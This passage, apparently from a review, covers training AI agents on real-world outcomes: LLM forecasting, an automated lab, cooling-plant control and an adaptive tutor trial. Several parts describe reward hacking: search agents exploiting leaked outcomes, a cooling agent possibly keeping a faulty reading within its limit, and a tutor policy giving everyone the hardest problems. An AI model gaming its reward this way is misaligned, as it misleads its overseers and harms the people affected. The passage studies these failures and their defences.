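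The trained model then answered 1,265 later questions, with seven forecasts combined for each. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Market prices were still much more accurate, scoring 0.151. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question, buying "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and "no" if it was below. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, or 12%, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money if it uses information that the price doesn't reflect. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%.

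The simulation charged one cent per bet for costs and assumed that shares were available at the last quoted price. Even the untrained model made a profit, so some of those prices may have been out of date. The training reward was the Brier score, and profit was used only to evaluate the model.

### Why the usual method makes forecasters overconfident

GRPO divides credit by the spread of rewards in each group, which pushes a model's forecasts towards certainty. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's two attempts are 70% and 90%. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither on average. If the event happens, the reward for 90% is 0.08 higher than for 70%. If it doesn't, the reward for 70% is 0.32 higher. The first case is four times as likely and the second difference is four times as large, so they cancel out. Dividing by the spread makes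 both differences the same size, so training favours 90% over 70% because it gets the higher reward four times out of five.

In the Polymarket work, ordinary GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including some at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Removing it also made the model sometimes reason in gibberish or switch to Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

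*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious. In its tests, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) warns that training on scores like Brier degrades calibration in practice. This warning seems too general, because several forecasters trained without the division became better calibrated.

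### Later forecasters

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used no prediction-market questions. Software generated 5,120 training questions from news articles, and a separate language model read later articles to find out what had happened. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. But the original Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

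Always answering 50% is an easy baseline to beat. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* uses a scale on which that strategy scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes", and answering 18.8% every time scored 22.3. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research notes and forecasting tools, training added only three points.

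Chandak and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions that have a short answer, such as a name, instead of yes or no. The model gave its best guess and its confidence in that guess. When they rewarded it with a version of the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported with 10% confidence, earned only 0.01 more on average than "Unknown", so the model gained little by guessing. Adding a point for each correct answer raised this difference to 0.11 without changing which confidence it was best to report. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers. The trained eight-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 new questions.

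In all of this work, developers collected the news before training. Two projects from October 2026 let the agent search for news itself, so the reward also affects what it looks up. In one, Ye and colleagues asked their agent about each of 1,028 events on several dates, so one outcome could be used to score about four forecasts. For questions with several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them and can reach 2. Training on several dates per event lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668.

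They then gave different models the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found. The trained agent's articles improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained agent beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Training therefore made the agent somewhat better at searching and much better at turning evidence into probabilities.

The other project, *Do Your Own Research* by Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), shows how misleading a ranking can be. Their agent, trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, scored 0.254 (lower is better) and beat all four commercial models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those with market prices that implied a nearly certain answer. Training did improve the agent's calibration,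 and it increased the share of questions on which the agent submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly all.

### When the answer leaks

These results mean little if the model could find out the answers. The simplest way for answers to leak is through the model's original training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates questions resolved before the training data ends, whose answers the model may remember, from "clean" questions resolved afterwards. Developers usually train and test only on clean questions.

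Questions can also contain their own answers, as did over 40% of the generated questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected. They had a language model rewrite these questions and discarded any that still contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

Choosing only resolved questions creates a subtler leak. Suppose someone collects questions in June and finds "Will the hotel cancel its order before December?" already resolved. The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to "no" until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited the Polymarket test to questions originally due to close by the time they collected them.

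Search is the hardest source of leakage to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Forecasts based on pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, while those based on the pages with the most serious leaks scored 0.10 (lower is better). Later information gets past the filter because website owners update old articles without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a search engine may also use later data to rank old pages, which is difficult to fix with a filter.

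An agent that searches during training can hack its reward by exploiting leaks. It earns the most by finding pages that reveal the outcome, a skill that is useless for real forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences: filtering searches by date, having a language model check each search result, cutting off data series at the forecast date, and blocking sites that publish the outcome. Instead of live search, Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and only included articles from at least a month before the question resolved.

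Strict filters can also remove legitimate evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the agent had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the pages the agent tried to open, so the agent reasoned from the 2024 election campaign and gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, and the agent earned a high reward despite its badly outdated reasoning.

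The safest test uses events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains an agent on new outcomes as they arrive, and its forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. AI has done worse in live contests than in tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, and a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four. Mantic's system beat most professionals in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, but that was before the company trained a model on outcomes.

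### Real outcomes without real actions

Forecasting avoids several of the problems that make real-world outcomes hard to learn from. An agent's forecast about a past event can't change it, so developers can score multiple forecasts against the same outcome. If the agent were setting a price in a shop, they would see the result of only the price it chose. Wrong forecasts during training also do no harm, and the agent can't increase its reward by manipulating the outcome.

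For the same reason, the agent doesn't learn how to influence outcomes. It may become good at predicting which hotels will renew their orders without learning which email would persuade a hesitant one to renew. To learn that from outcomes, it has to act and see what changes, as it can in a laboratory.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them, and the reactions usually ran for 20 hours. The protein glows, so its brightness shows how much a recipe produced. The laboratory sent the results back to GPT-5 as a data file.

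Six rounds tested 29,527 recipes in six months, and the last three took two months. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. GPT-5 was told to reduce the cost and could read the results, but Smith and colleagues don't describe training it on them. Any learning came from the text the model received, without changing its weights.

It's hard to know how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, and any of these changes could have contributed. The $698 figure comes from the paper on the previous record, whose researchers used their own extract.

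The gain also depends on the reaction container. The cheapest recipe produced 27% more protein than the record recipe in small tubes, but only about 16% more in the plates where the robots did most of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the results cover one protein and one production system. When tested on twelve other proteins, one of the new recipes made six in clearly visible amounts.

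In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded the proposed experiments before the robots ran them. Some of the best recipes came from experiments with high grades and others from experiments with low grades. Smith and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, but it suggests that the grades were a poor substitute for measurement, which bears on Silver and Sutton's argument against prejudgements.

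### Training on laboratory results

Other researchers have used measurements to change a model's weights. *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* starts with ProGen2, a model that writes protein sequences much as a chatbot writes text. The researchers measured how well many variants of an enzyme did a job the enzyme hadn't evolved to do. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce the better of two examples. After one round of measuring and training, they made some of the model's new designs in the laboratory. The best was 16 times as good as the original enzyme and three times as good as the best variant in the training data, so the model had done more than copy its best example.

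*Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* reports that a similar approach produced more high-performing proteins than untrained models did across five protein families. As with rBio, the reward can come from a network fitted to laboratory results, so the designs still need testing.

Many laboratories can make only a few hundred measurements. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* finds that it can then be better to leave the protein model's weights unchanged and use a second, smaller model to guide generation. The smaller model learns from each batch of measurements and helps choose what to test next by estimating which new sequences are promising or uncertain.

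Some companies want to use physical experiments directly as the reward for training general AI scientists. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes Periodic Labs' plan to do this. The company hopes to discover a high-temperature superconductor. In a 2026 talk, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Rishabh Agarwal of Periodic Labs said that the supply of fast automated laboratories is a bottleneck.

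A laboratory's speed matters as well as its capacity. GPT-5's laboratory tested more recipes than the roughly 17,000 forecasts that Afifi and colleagues used to train their agent. But their agent could adjust its policy 33 times during training, whereas the laboratory completed six rounds. Even at the pace of its last three rounds, the laboratory would need almost two years to complete 33 rounds.

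## Field trials with energy use as the reward

An agent that runs a large building's cooling plant can get a new result every five minutes, because its actions affect the plant's electricity use almost at once. This makes credit assignment much easier than for an agent running a shop, where regular customers may leave gradually over months. Operators already meter the electricity because they pay for it. The reward is also hard to fake, since an agent that can only set temperatures, flows and switches cannot edit the meter readings.

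### How the Trane agent chose its settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that provides building management systems. The agent controlled chiller plants, which cool water and pump it round a building. The chillers work like large refrigerators, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder takes more power but lets the chillers use less, and the best balance depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

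Fixed rules normally make these decisions. The agent instead received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was

$$r_t = -E_t$$

where $E_t$ is the energy the plant used in that five-minute step.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plant's own data. Ten small neural networks predicted what would follow from any combination of settings over the next 15 minutes. Each network predicted the plant's average power and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as the highest water temperature. The average prediction of this ensemble is $\mu$, and the spread is $\sigma$. At each step, the agent worked as follows:

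1. It listed up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed all fixed rules about the settings themselves.
2. It discarded any combination that might push a measurement past its limit $u$, keeping only those with $\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$.
3. In 95% of cases it *exploited* what it had learned, by choosing the combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, where $E$ now stands for predicted energy use.
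4. In the other 5% it *explored*, by choosing at random but favouring combinations with a low $\mu_E - \sigma_E$.

Suppose the water must not get warmer than 45°F (about 7°C), and the agent has three options:

| Settings | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 kW | 44.5 ± 1.0°F |
| B | 420 ± 5 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F |
| C | 410 ± 30 kW | 43.5 ± 0.5°F |

The agent discards A because the water might reach 45.5°F. Most of the time it exploits, and uncertainty makes it cautious, so it chooses B, whose score of 425 is lower than C's 440. Occasionally it explores, and the same uncertainty leads it to favour C, which might need only 380 kW. Trying C produces a real measurement, and the networks were retrained every day on the new data.

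Because the agent looked only 15 minutes ahead, the trial says little about the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

### Two sites, alternating days

One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the agent and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each changeover, when the previous controller could still affect the results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and demand for cooling, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in those conditions.

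The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as reliably. This is stronger evidence than the Tmall pricing trial, because both controllers ran the same plant in similar conditions. Trane's rules were also a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the plants for the trial.

The agent saved more in cool weather and when demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines run close to full capacity, so the agent has fewer choices. The average saving therefore depends on the climate. For example, an agent that saves 3% in hot hours and 15% in cool ones would save 9% on average where half the hours are hot, and 5.4% where 80% are.

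Savings grew during the trial, but this doesn't prove that the agent was learning, because cooler weather and software fixes may have contributed. Hand-written rules, rather than the agent, chose how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues had no time to test each part of the system separately, so the 9% and 13% savings are results for the whole system.

The reward covered only the chiller plant, so the agent wasn't penalized if warmer water made fans elsewhere in the building work harder and use more electricity.

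### Limits that people had to write down

An agent rewarded only for saving energy would earn the highest possible reward by switching the cooling plant off, which would leave the occupants too hot. Energy use can therefore serve as the reward only if something else protects comfort and equipment. The Trane trial protected them with 59 constraints on the agent's settings and 24 on later measurements.

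People had to write all of these constraints by hand. Building managers can easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never needed to list every such situation in advance. One temperature limit combined two minimums and a maximum over six other quantities, some of which could change over time. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action, and sometimes they banned sensible actions that Trane's own rule-based controller took regularly. Luo and colleagues found such mistakes by comparing the agent's decisions with those of Trane's controller, and then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

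A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the building gets too warm. But if the penalty is 10 points and the energy saved by overheating adds 12, the agent will overheat the building. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people involved. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, add that penalties often fail to enforce hard physical limits.

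A constraint removes the trade-off, but it works only as well as the agent's predictions, so the trial had a fallback. If the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, control switched to Trane's rules, and the agent could resume only after a person flipped a switch.

### Learning from 300 samples a day

Roughly 300 samples a day is a lot by laboratory standards but not much for training a neural network. The building managers expected the agent to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks, when it would have only about 10,000 examples.

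Luo and colleagues also had almost a year of records from the old rules, but these were of limited use because the rules had kept many settings the same throughout. A network trained on them could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone, so it learned to ignore the agent's actions. Its average error was low, but it was useless for choosing between actions. The honey seller's records of her sale sign had the same flaw.

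To catch this, the team wrote tests based on what engineers knew. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one at low demand but less at high demand. A test took a recorded situation, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the network's prediction changed in the right direction. In early versions, the prediction didn't change at all. The team then reduced the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different predictions their own inputs. Finally, it trained the networks only on data from days when the agent was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. The networks learned more from a few weeks of the agent's varied actions than from months of the rules' repetitive ones.

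The plant also kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and scale build up, and regain it after cleaning. Temperature sensors drift out of calibration, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them.

The agent learned to work around some of this drift. In one case, water in the main supply pipe had to be at or below 45°F, and a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the pipe. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, because slightly warmer water takes less energy to produce. But the two readings don't show which sensor was wrong. If it was the pipe sensor, the water was really at 47°F, and the agent had learned to keep a faulty reading within the limit while the water exceeded it.

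### Later work in data centres

The 2021 trial used networks that are tiny by today's standards. Later projects have moved the learning away from the live plant, where exploring uses extra energy and risks overheating.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent that controls the flow of air into a data centre. The agent trained in a physics-based simulator of the building, starting from recorded conditions and learning from the actions with the best predicted results. In a pilot that began in 2021, it reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta was extending the system to its other data centres in 2024. The post compares the agent's airflow with the old controller's setting over one week, but doesn't describe a trial that alternated between the two, so the savings are harder to assess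 than Trane's.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 15 to 20 months of records from each of two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They used no simulator, and the agent did not practise on the live system. It then controlled the fans and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units for more than 2,000 hours in 2024.

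Its reward was a formula:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m - \beta_4 \sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$, $o_m$ is how far its water valve is open, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air it blows out. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. The limits are $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$, the $\beta$ terms are weights, and $r_0$ keeps the reward positive.

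The reward cubes fan speed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power, so an agent that coordinates all the units can save energy without cooling less. The logarithms penalize heat. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 for a sensor two degrees below its limit and 2.13 for one two degrees above it.

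Zhan and colleagues trained the agent on a proxy for energy use and judged it by actual energy use. For each unit of electricity the servers used, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less than under the old controllers, and the cold aisles never exceeded their limit of 25°C.

The old controllers' records had the same weakness as Trane's, since some fans had run at nearly constant speed for long periods. Zhan and colleagues made up for this partly by building physics into the network. The network had to predict temperature changes both forwards and backwards in time, and the two predictions had to agree. Without this requirement, the agent saved less energy in a small test room with 22 servers. In the same room, two other learning methods used little energy but let the air get too warm.

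The comparison is weaker than Trane's. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads instead of alternating the controllers, and the 21% comes from comparing one day in November with a few hours in May. In a longer and more convincing test, the agent controlled four units for two weeks and the old controllers ran them for the next two. The agent used less energy at every level of server load.

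The savings are also small in absolute terms, at about 5 kW in one room and 7 kW in the other, where the servers use around 600 kW. The chillers and pumps that supply the cold water use energy too, and the agent tended to open the water valves slightly further. A large hidden increase in energy use seems unlikely, because the water has to carry away the servers' heat however the fans run, and the pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed steady when the agent took over.

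### Google's 40% claim

A much larger and better-known figure is the 40% cut in Google's data centre cooling bill, which Evans and Gao (2016) announced in a blog post, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The wording of the claim varies. The World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016) gives the reduction as "as much as 40%", while MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* says that the system achieved 40% consistently.

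The published evidence included a graph of a "typical day of testing", reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Uses DeepMind AI To Slash Data Centre Energy Use*, which marks when Google turned the system's recommendations on and off. Switching a system on and off is a reasonable quick check, but one selected day can't establish an average saving. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility, and attributes this criticism to a 2018 paper by Google's own researchers. The objection is fair, whoever first made it, because outsiders can't check the 40% figure from a blog post.

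The 2016 system may also not have used reinforcement learning. According to InfoQ (2016), Google trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's future efficiency, measured as its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. People then carried out the system's recommendations. The system described could have learned entirely from past data, without trial and error.

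The case is stronger for its successor, which controlled the cooling directly and which Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. CFOtech Australia's *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* explains that every five minutes the system predicted the energy use of possible actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. MacSurfer reports that the system's savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to this one.

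*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the Trane trial as reinforcement learning but treats Google's data centres as unconfirmed until a public first-hand source shows that the controller used more than predictive control. That caution is reasonable for the 2016 system. For the 2018 system, the doubt is mostly about documentation, because the system would also count as reinforcement learning if it used an algorithm like Trane's.

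Google's own researchers have used the term "reinforcement learning" loosely. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) call their work an application of reinforcement learning "in the wild". Their agent explored a server floor for a few hours, learned a model of it, and used the model to plan, which engineers would usually call predictive control with a learned model. Jadhav and Liu describe the paper's 17.9% cost reduction as rigorously documented, which makes it better evidence of what Google achieved than the 40% figure.

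### Simulated and measured savings

Most published savings come from simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) reported a 22% improvement in a simulated data centre. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) saved at most 12.1% in simulated buildings and said they had found on-site testing too difficult.

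The percentages look comparable, but they measure different things:

| Work | Training signal | Reported saving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Measured energy use of the chiller plant | 9% and 13% of the plant's energy | Old rules, on alternating days |
| Zhan and colleagues | Formula using recorded fan speeds, valves and temperatures | 14–21% of the air units' energy, relative to server load | Old controllers, in other periods |
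| Meta | Results predicted by a simulator | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Old controller |
| Moriyama and colleagues | Results in a simulator | 22%, simulated | Controller built into the simulator |

Only the Trane agent in this table learned directly from measured energy use. Results from the others suggest that a good formula or simulator can replace measurements during training, as long as someone checks the real consumption afterwards.

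The simulated savings aren't always the largest, so no simple discount applies to them. Jadhav and Liu estimated one part of the gap for the cooling system of Frontier, an American supercomputer. They built a physics model that closely matched a year of real data, then used conventional optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. The best settings saved 30.1% of energy in the model, or 27.8% when they limited how quickly pumps and temperatures could change. But the real system pumped 2.9 times as much water as safety required, so the savings depend on the model being accurate at much lower flows than usual.

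Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found that 18 of 28 studies of data-centre control relied on simulation alone, and only five used physical hardware or a working facility. They classified the studies from the abstracts, so the counts are approximate. None of the 28 accounted for the water that data centres withdraw. Evaporating water can do some of a chiller's cooling, so an agent rewarded only for saving electricity may use more water, and a study that doesn't measure water would not show the increase.

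## Field trials with exam results

Silver and Sutton propose exam results as a reward for AI tutors. A course may produce only one exam mark per student, whereas a cooling plant's meter gives a new reading every five minutes. In a large trial in Taipei, researchers used the exam only to evaluate their system and gave it a different reward.

### Five months of Python

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python course that 1,047 students from ten high schools took in 2025. Students watched recorded lectures and solved practice problems online, usually 15 for each of ten modules. They could retry a problem as often as they liked but had to solve it before moving on. A chatbot offered hints but was instructed not to reveal the answer.

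The trial compared two ways of ordering the problems. A random half of the students worked through each module's problems in a fixed order, from easy to very hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem. Both groups had the same lectures and chatbot, and all students had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module.

At the end, students sat a two-hour handwritten exam without devices, and external graders marked it. Students in the fixed-order group averaged 31.8 marks out of 100, and those in the adaptive group averaged 3.6 marks more. That is a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for school, year and background. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 6.9 marks, so the true benefit could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

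Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Even if the algorithm helped both groups equally, a difference this large would appear about one time in 15.

### How the algorithm chose problems

The algorithm treats a student's skill as a hidden state and infers it mainly from how many *meaningful attempts* the student needs to solve a problem. A language model reads the successive versions of the student's code and counts only those that change the logic, ignoring typo fixes and formatting changes. This count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

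A simple student model predicts how practice reduces the number of attempts. Let $S_t$ be the attempts a student would need on a standard problem after $t$ problems, and $a_t$ the difficulty of the next one, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Then

$$S_{t+1} = c_2 + (S_t - c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a_t)}, \qquad S_0 = c_1 + c_2$$

Here $c_2$ is the level the student will eventually reach, $c_1$ is the room for improvement, and $\tau$ is the learning speed. The equation assumes that harder problems teach more. The model predicts that the student will need $0.9\,(1+a_t)\,S_{t+1}$ meaningful attempts on the problem itself.

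Nobody knows a student's three numbers in advance, so the algorithm uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a list of candidate sets taken from earlier students and gives each a probability. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, both with $c_1 = 4$ and $c_2 = 1$. One describes a fast learner ($\tau = 0.5$) and the other a slow learner ($\tau = 0.1$). For a first problem of medium difficulty, the model predicts 4.2 attempts for the fast learner and 7.6 for the slow one. The probability that the student is the fast learner rises from 50% to 73% if they need four attempts and falls to 21% if they need eight.

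Conversations with the chatbot help set the starting probabilities. A second model uses a student's earlier work, including whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers, to predict whether the student will be fast or slow.

To choose a problem, the algorithm takes each of the four difficulty levels in turn and simulates the next ten problems 50 times. It picks the level with the highest average total reward, and plans again after every real problem. The reward for each step is

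$$r_t = 1 - 0.25\,|a_t - a^*_t|$$

where $a^*_t$ is the difficulty that Chung and colleagues considered right for the student's estimated skill. It starts at easy and goes up a level when the student has covered 40%, 60% and 80% of the distance to $c_2$. If every problem matched this target, the fast learner above would reach very hard problems at the third problem and the slow learner at the tenth.

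### Why the exam wasn't the reward

The algorithm got its reward from a student model and never received exam marks. The researchers wrote the model's equations by hand and calibrated them on a pilot with 52 students. They rewarded well-matched difficulty because education research suggests that it keeps students engaged and helps them learn. The trial is therefore evidence that software can apply this theory well enough to raise marks, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn how to teach from the marks themselves.

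Learning from marks would have been close to hopeless with so few students. Each mark arrives after the course is over and follows about 150 choices of problem, which makes credit assignment very hard. Marks also vary for many reasons unrelated to the order of problems. With a standard deviation of 1, the earlier sample-size formula for adverts becomes $n \approx 16/d^2$, so reliably detecting a gain of $d = 0.15$ takes about 710 students per group, or 1,420 in all. That is nearly twice as many as Chung and colleagues analysed. Ten schools could barely provide enough students to compare two finished policies, and training has to compare many. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports that a workshop on education listed delayed and noisy outcome measurements among the main challenges.

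Researchers can get more comparisons from the same students by randomising units smaller than a whole course. The British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) randomly assigned each tutoring request to either a human tutor or a human-supervised LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. This design works best for effects that appear soon after a session.

The substitute reward in Taipei also had a weakness. When Chung and colleagues trained a neural network with it in simulation, the network learned to give everyone the hardest problems. By the formula above, that policy would still earn 95% of the maximum reward over 15 problems with the fast learner and 85% with the slow one. The researchers had to penalise difficult early problems more heavily. They used the planning algorithm rather than this network in the schools.

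### How solid is the gain?

The analysis covers 770 students and leaves out 277. Of those left out, 94 had no exam result and 29 were in a classroom where graders or supervisors suspected cheating. Chung and colleagues had registered these two exclusions in advance. They also excluded 154 final-year students, who took a faster course in which the algorithm only started working about halfway through.

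Excluding the final-year students is reasonable, since students can't benefit from an algorithm that isn't running. But with them included, the gain falls to 0.116 standard deviations and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a school can expect from installing such a system, including any delays. The exclusion did at least remove similar numbers from each group, 140 students from the fixed-order group and 137 from the adaptive one.

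A bigger doubt is that students in the adaptive group received harder problems on average, so a fixed order that moved to harder problems sooner might have achieved some of the same gain. The trial didn't test such an order. Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using their pilot, where some students got problems of random difficulty and harder problems had no significant effect on marks. But that analysis had only 28 students, and its estimate, a gain of 0.42 standard deviations per difficulty level with a standard error of 0.36, is far too uncertain to rule the explanation out.

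Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement. Students in the adaptive group solved about as many problems as the others but made roughly 77 more attempts and spent more time. In a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't, extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. However, the trial did not randomise effort, and students who try harder may do better for other reasons. Chung and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.3 between the unmeasured influences on effort and on marks would be enough to cancel the mediated effect. Harder problems also take more attempts according to the algorithm's equations, so the extra attempts may partly reflect difficulty rather than engagement.

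More engagement doesn't guarantee more learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) cites a conversational tutor that students found more engaging than reading, but which gave them no significant short-term advantage.

Chung and colleagues say the gain equals "six to nine months" of schooling. They divide the gain of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.20 to 0.30 that students in high-performing countries gain in a school year, according to a World Bank framework. Using the same framework's pooled figure of 0.15 to 0.21, the gain would equal roughly nine to twelve months. Neither benchmark measures progress in a first programming course, where a beginner may improve very quickly. It's more informative to say that the gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

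### The earlier record

Researchers have used the mathematics of sequential decisions to order lessons since the early 1960s, before reinforcement learning was a field. Shayan Doroudi and colleagues reviewed these attempts in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* reports their finding that ideas from cognitive psychology and the learning sciences helped the algorithms do better. The Taipei system fits this pattern, since its reward came from a theory of learning.

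Chung and colleagues started from that review and compiled 31 comparisons from classrooms and online platforms. Fourteen showed a significant benefit, twelve showed none, and five had mixed results or showed a benefit only under some conditions. Many of the successes are less impressive than they look. Some systems beat only a random order, which is easier to beat than an easy-to-hard sequence like the one in Taipei. Some came with extra training for teachers, and some saved time or raised completion rates without any measured effect on learning.

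### Agents trained on real learners' results

A few agents have learned directly from test results, in courses short enough to provide them quickly. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, trained one live on a 90-minute linear algebra course for Amazon employees, with 1,987 people enrolled. It could assign up to twelve activities, such as videos and worked examples, before a six-question test that learners had also taken at the start. Leaving out a constant, the total reward was

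$$R = G - 0.2H$$

where $G$ is the number of questions that a learner got wrong at first and right at the end, and $H$ is the number of activities. Four activities that fix two questions earn 1.2, while twelve that fix three earn only 0.6.

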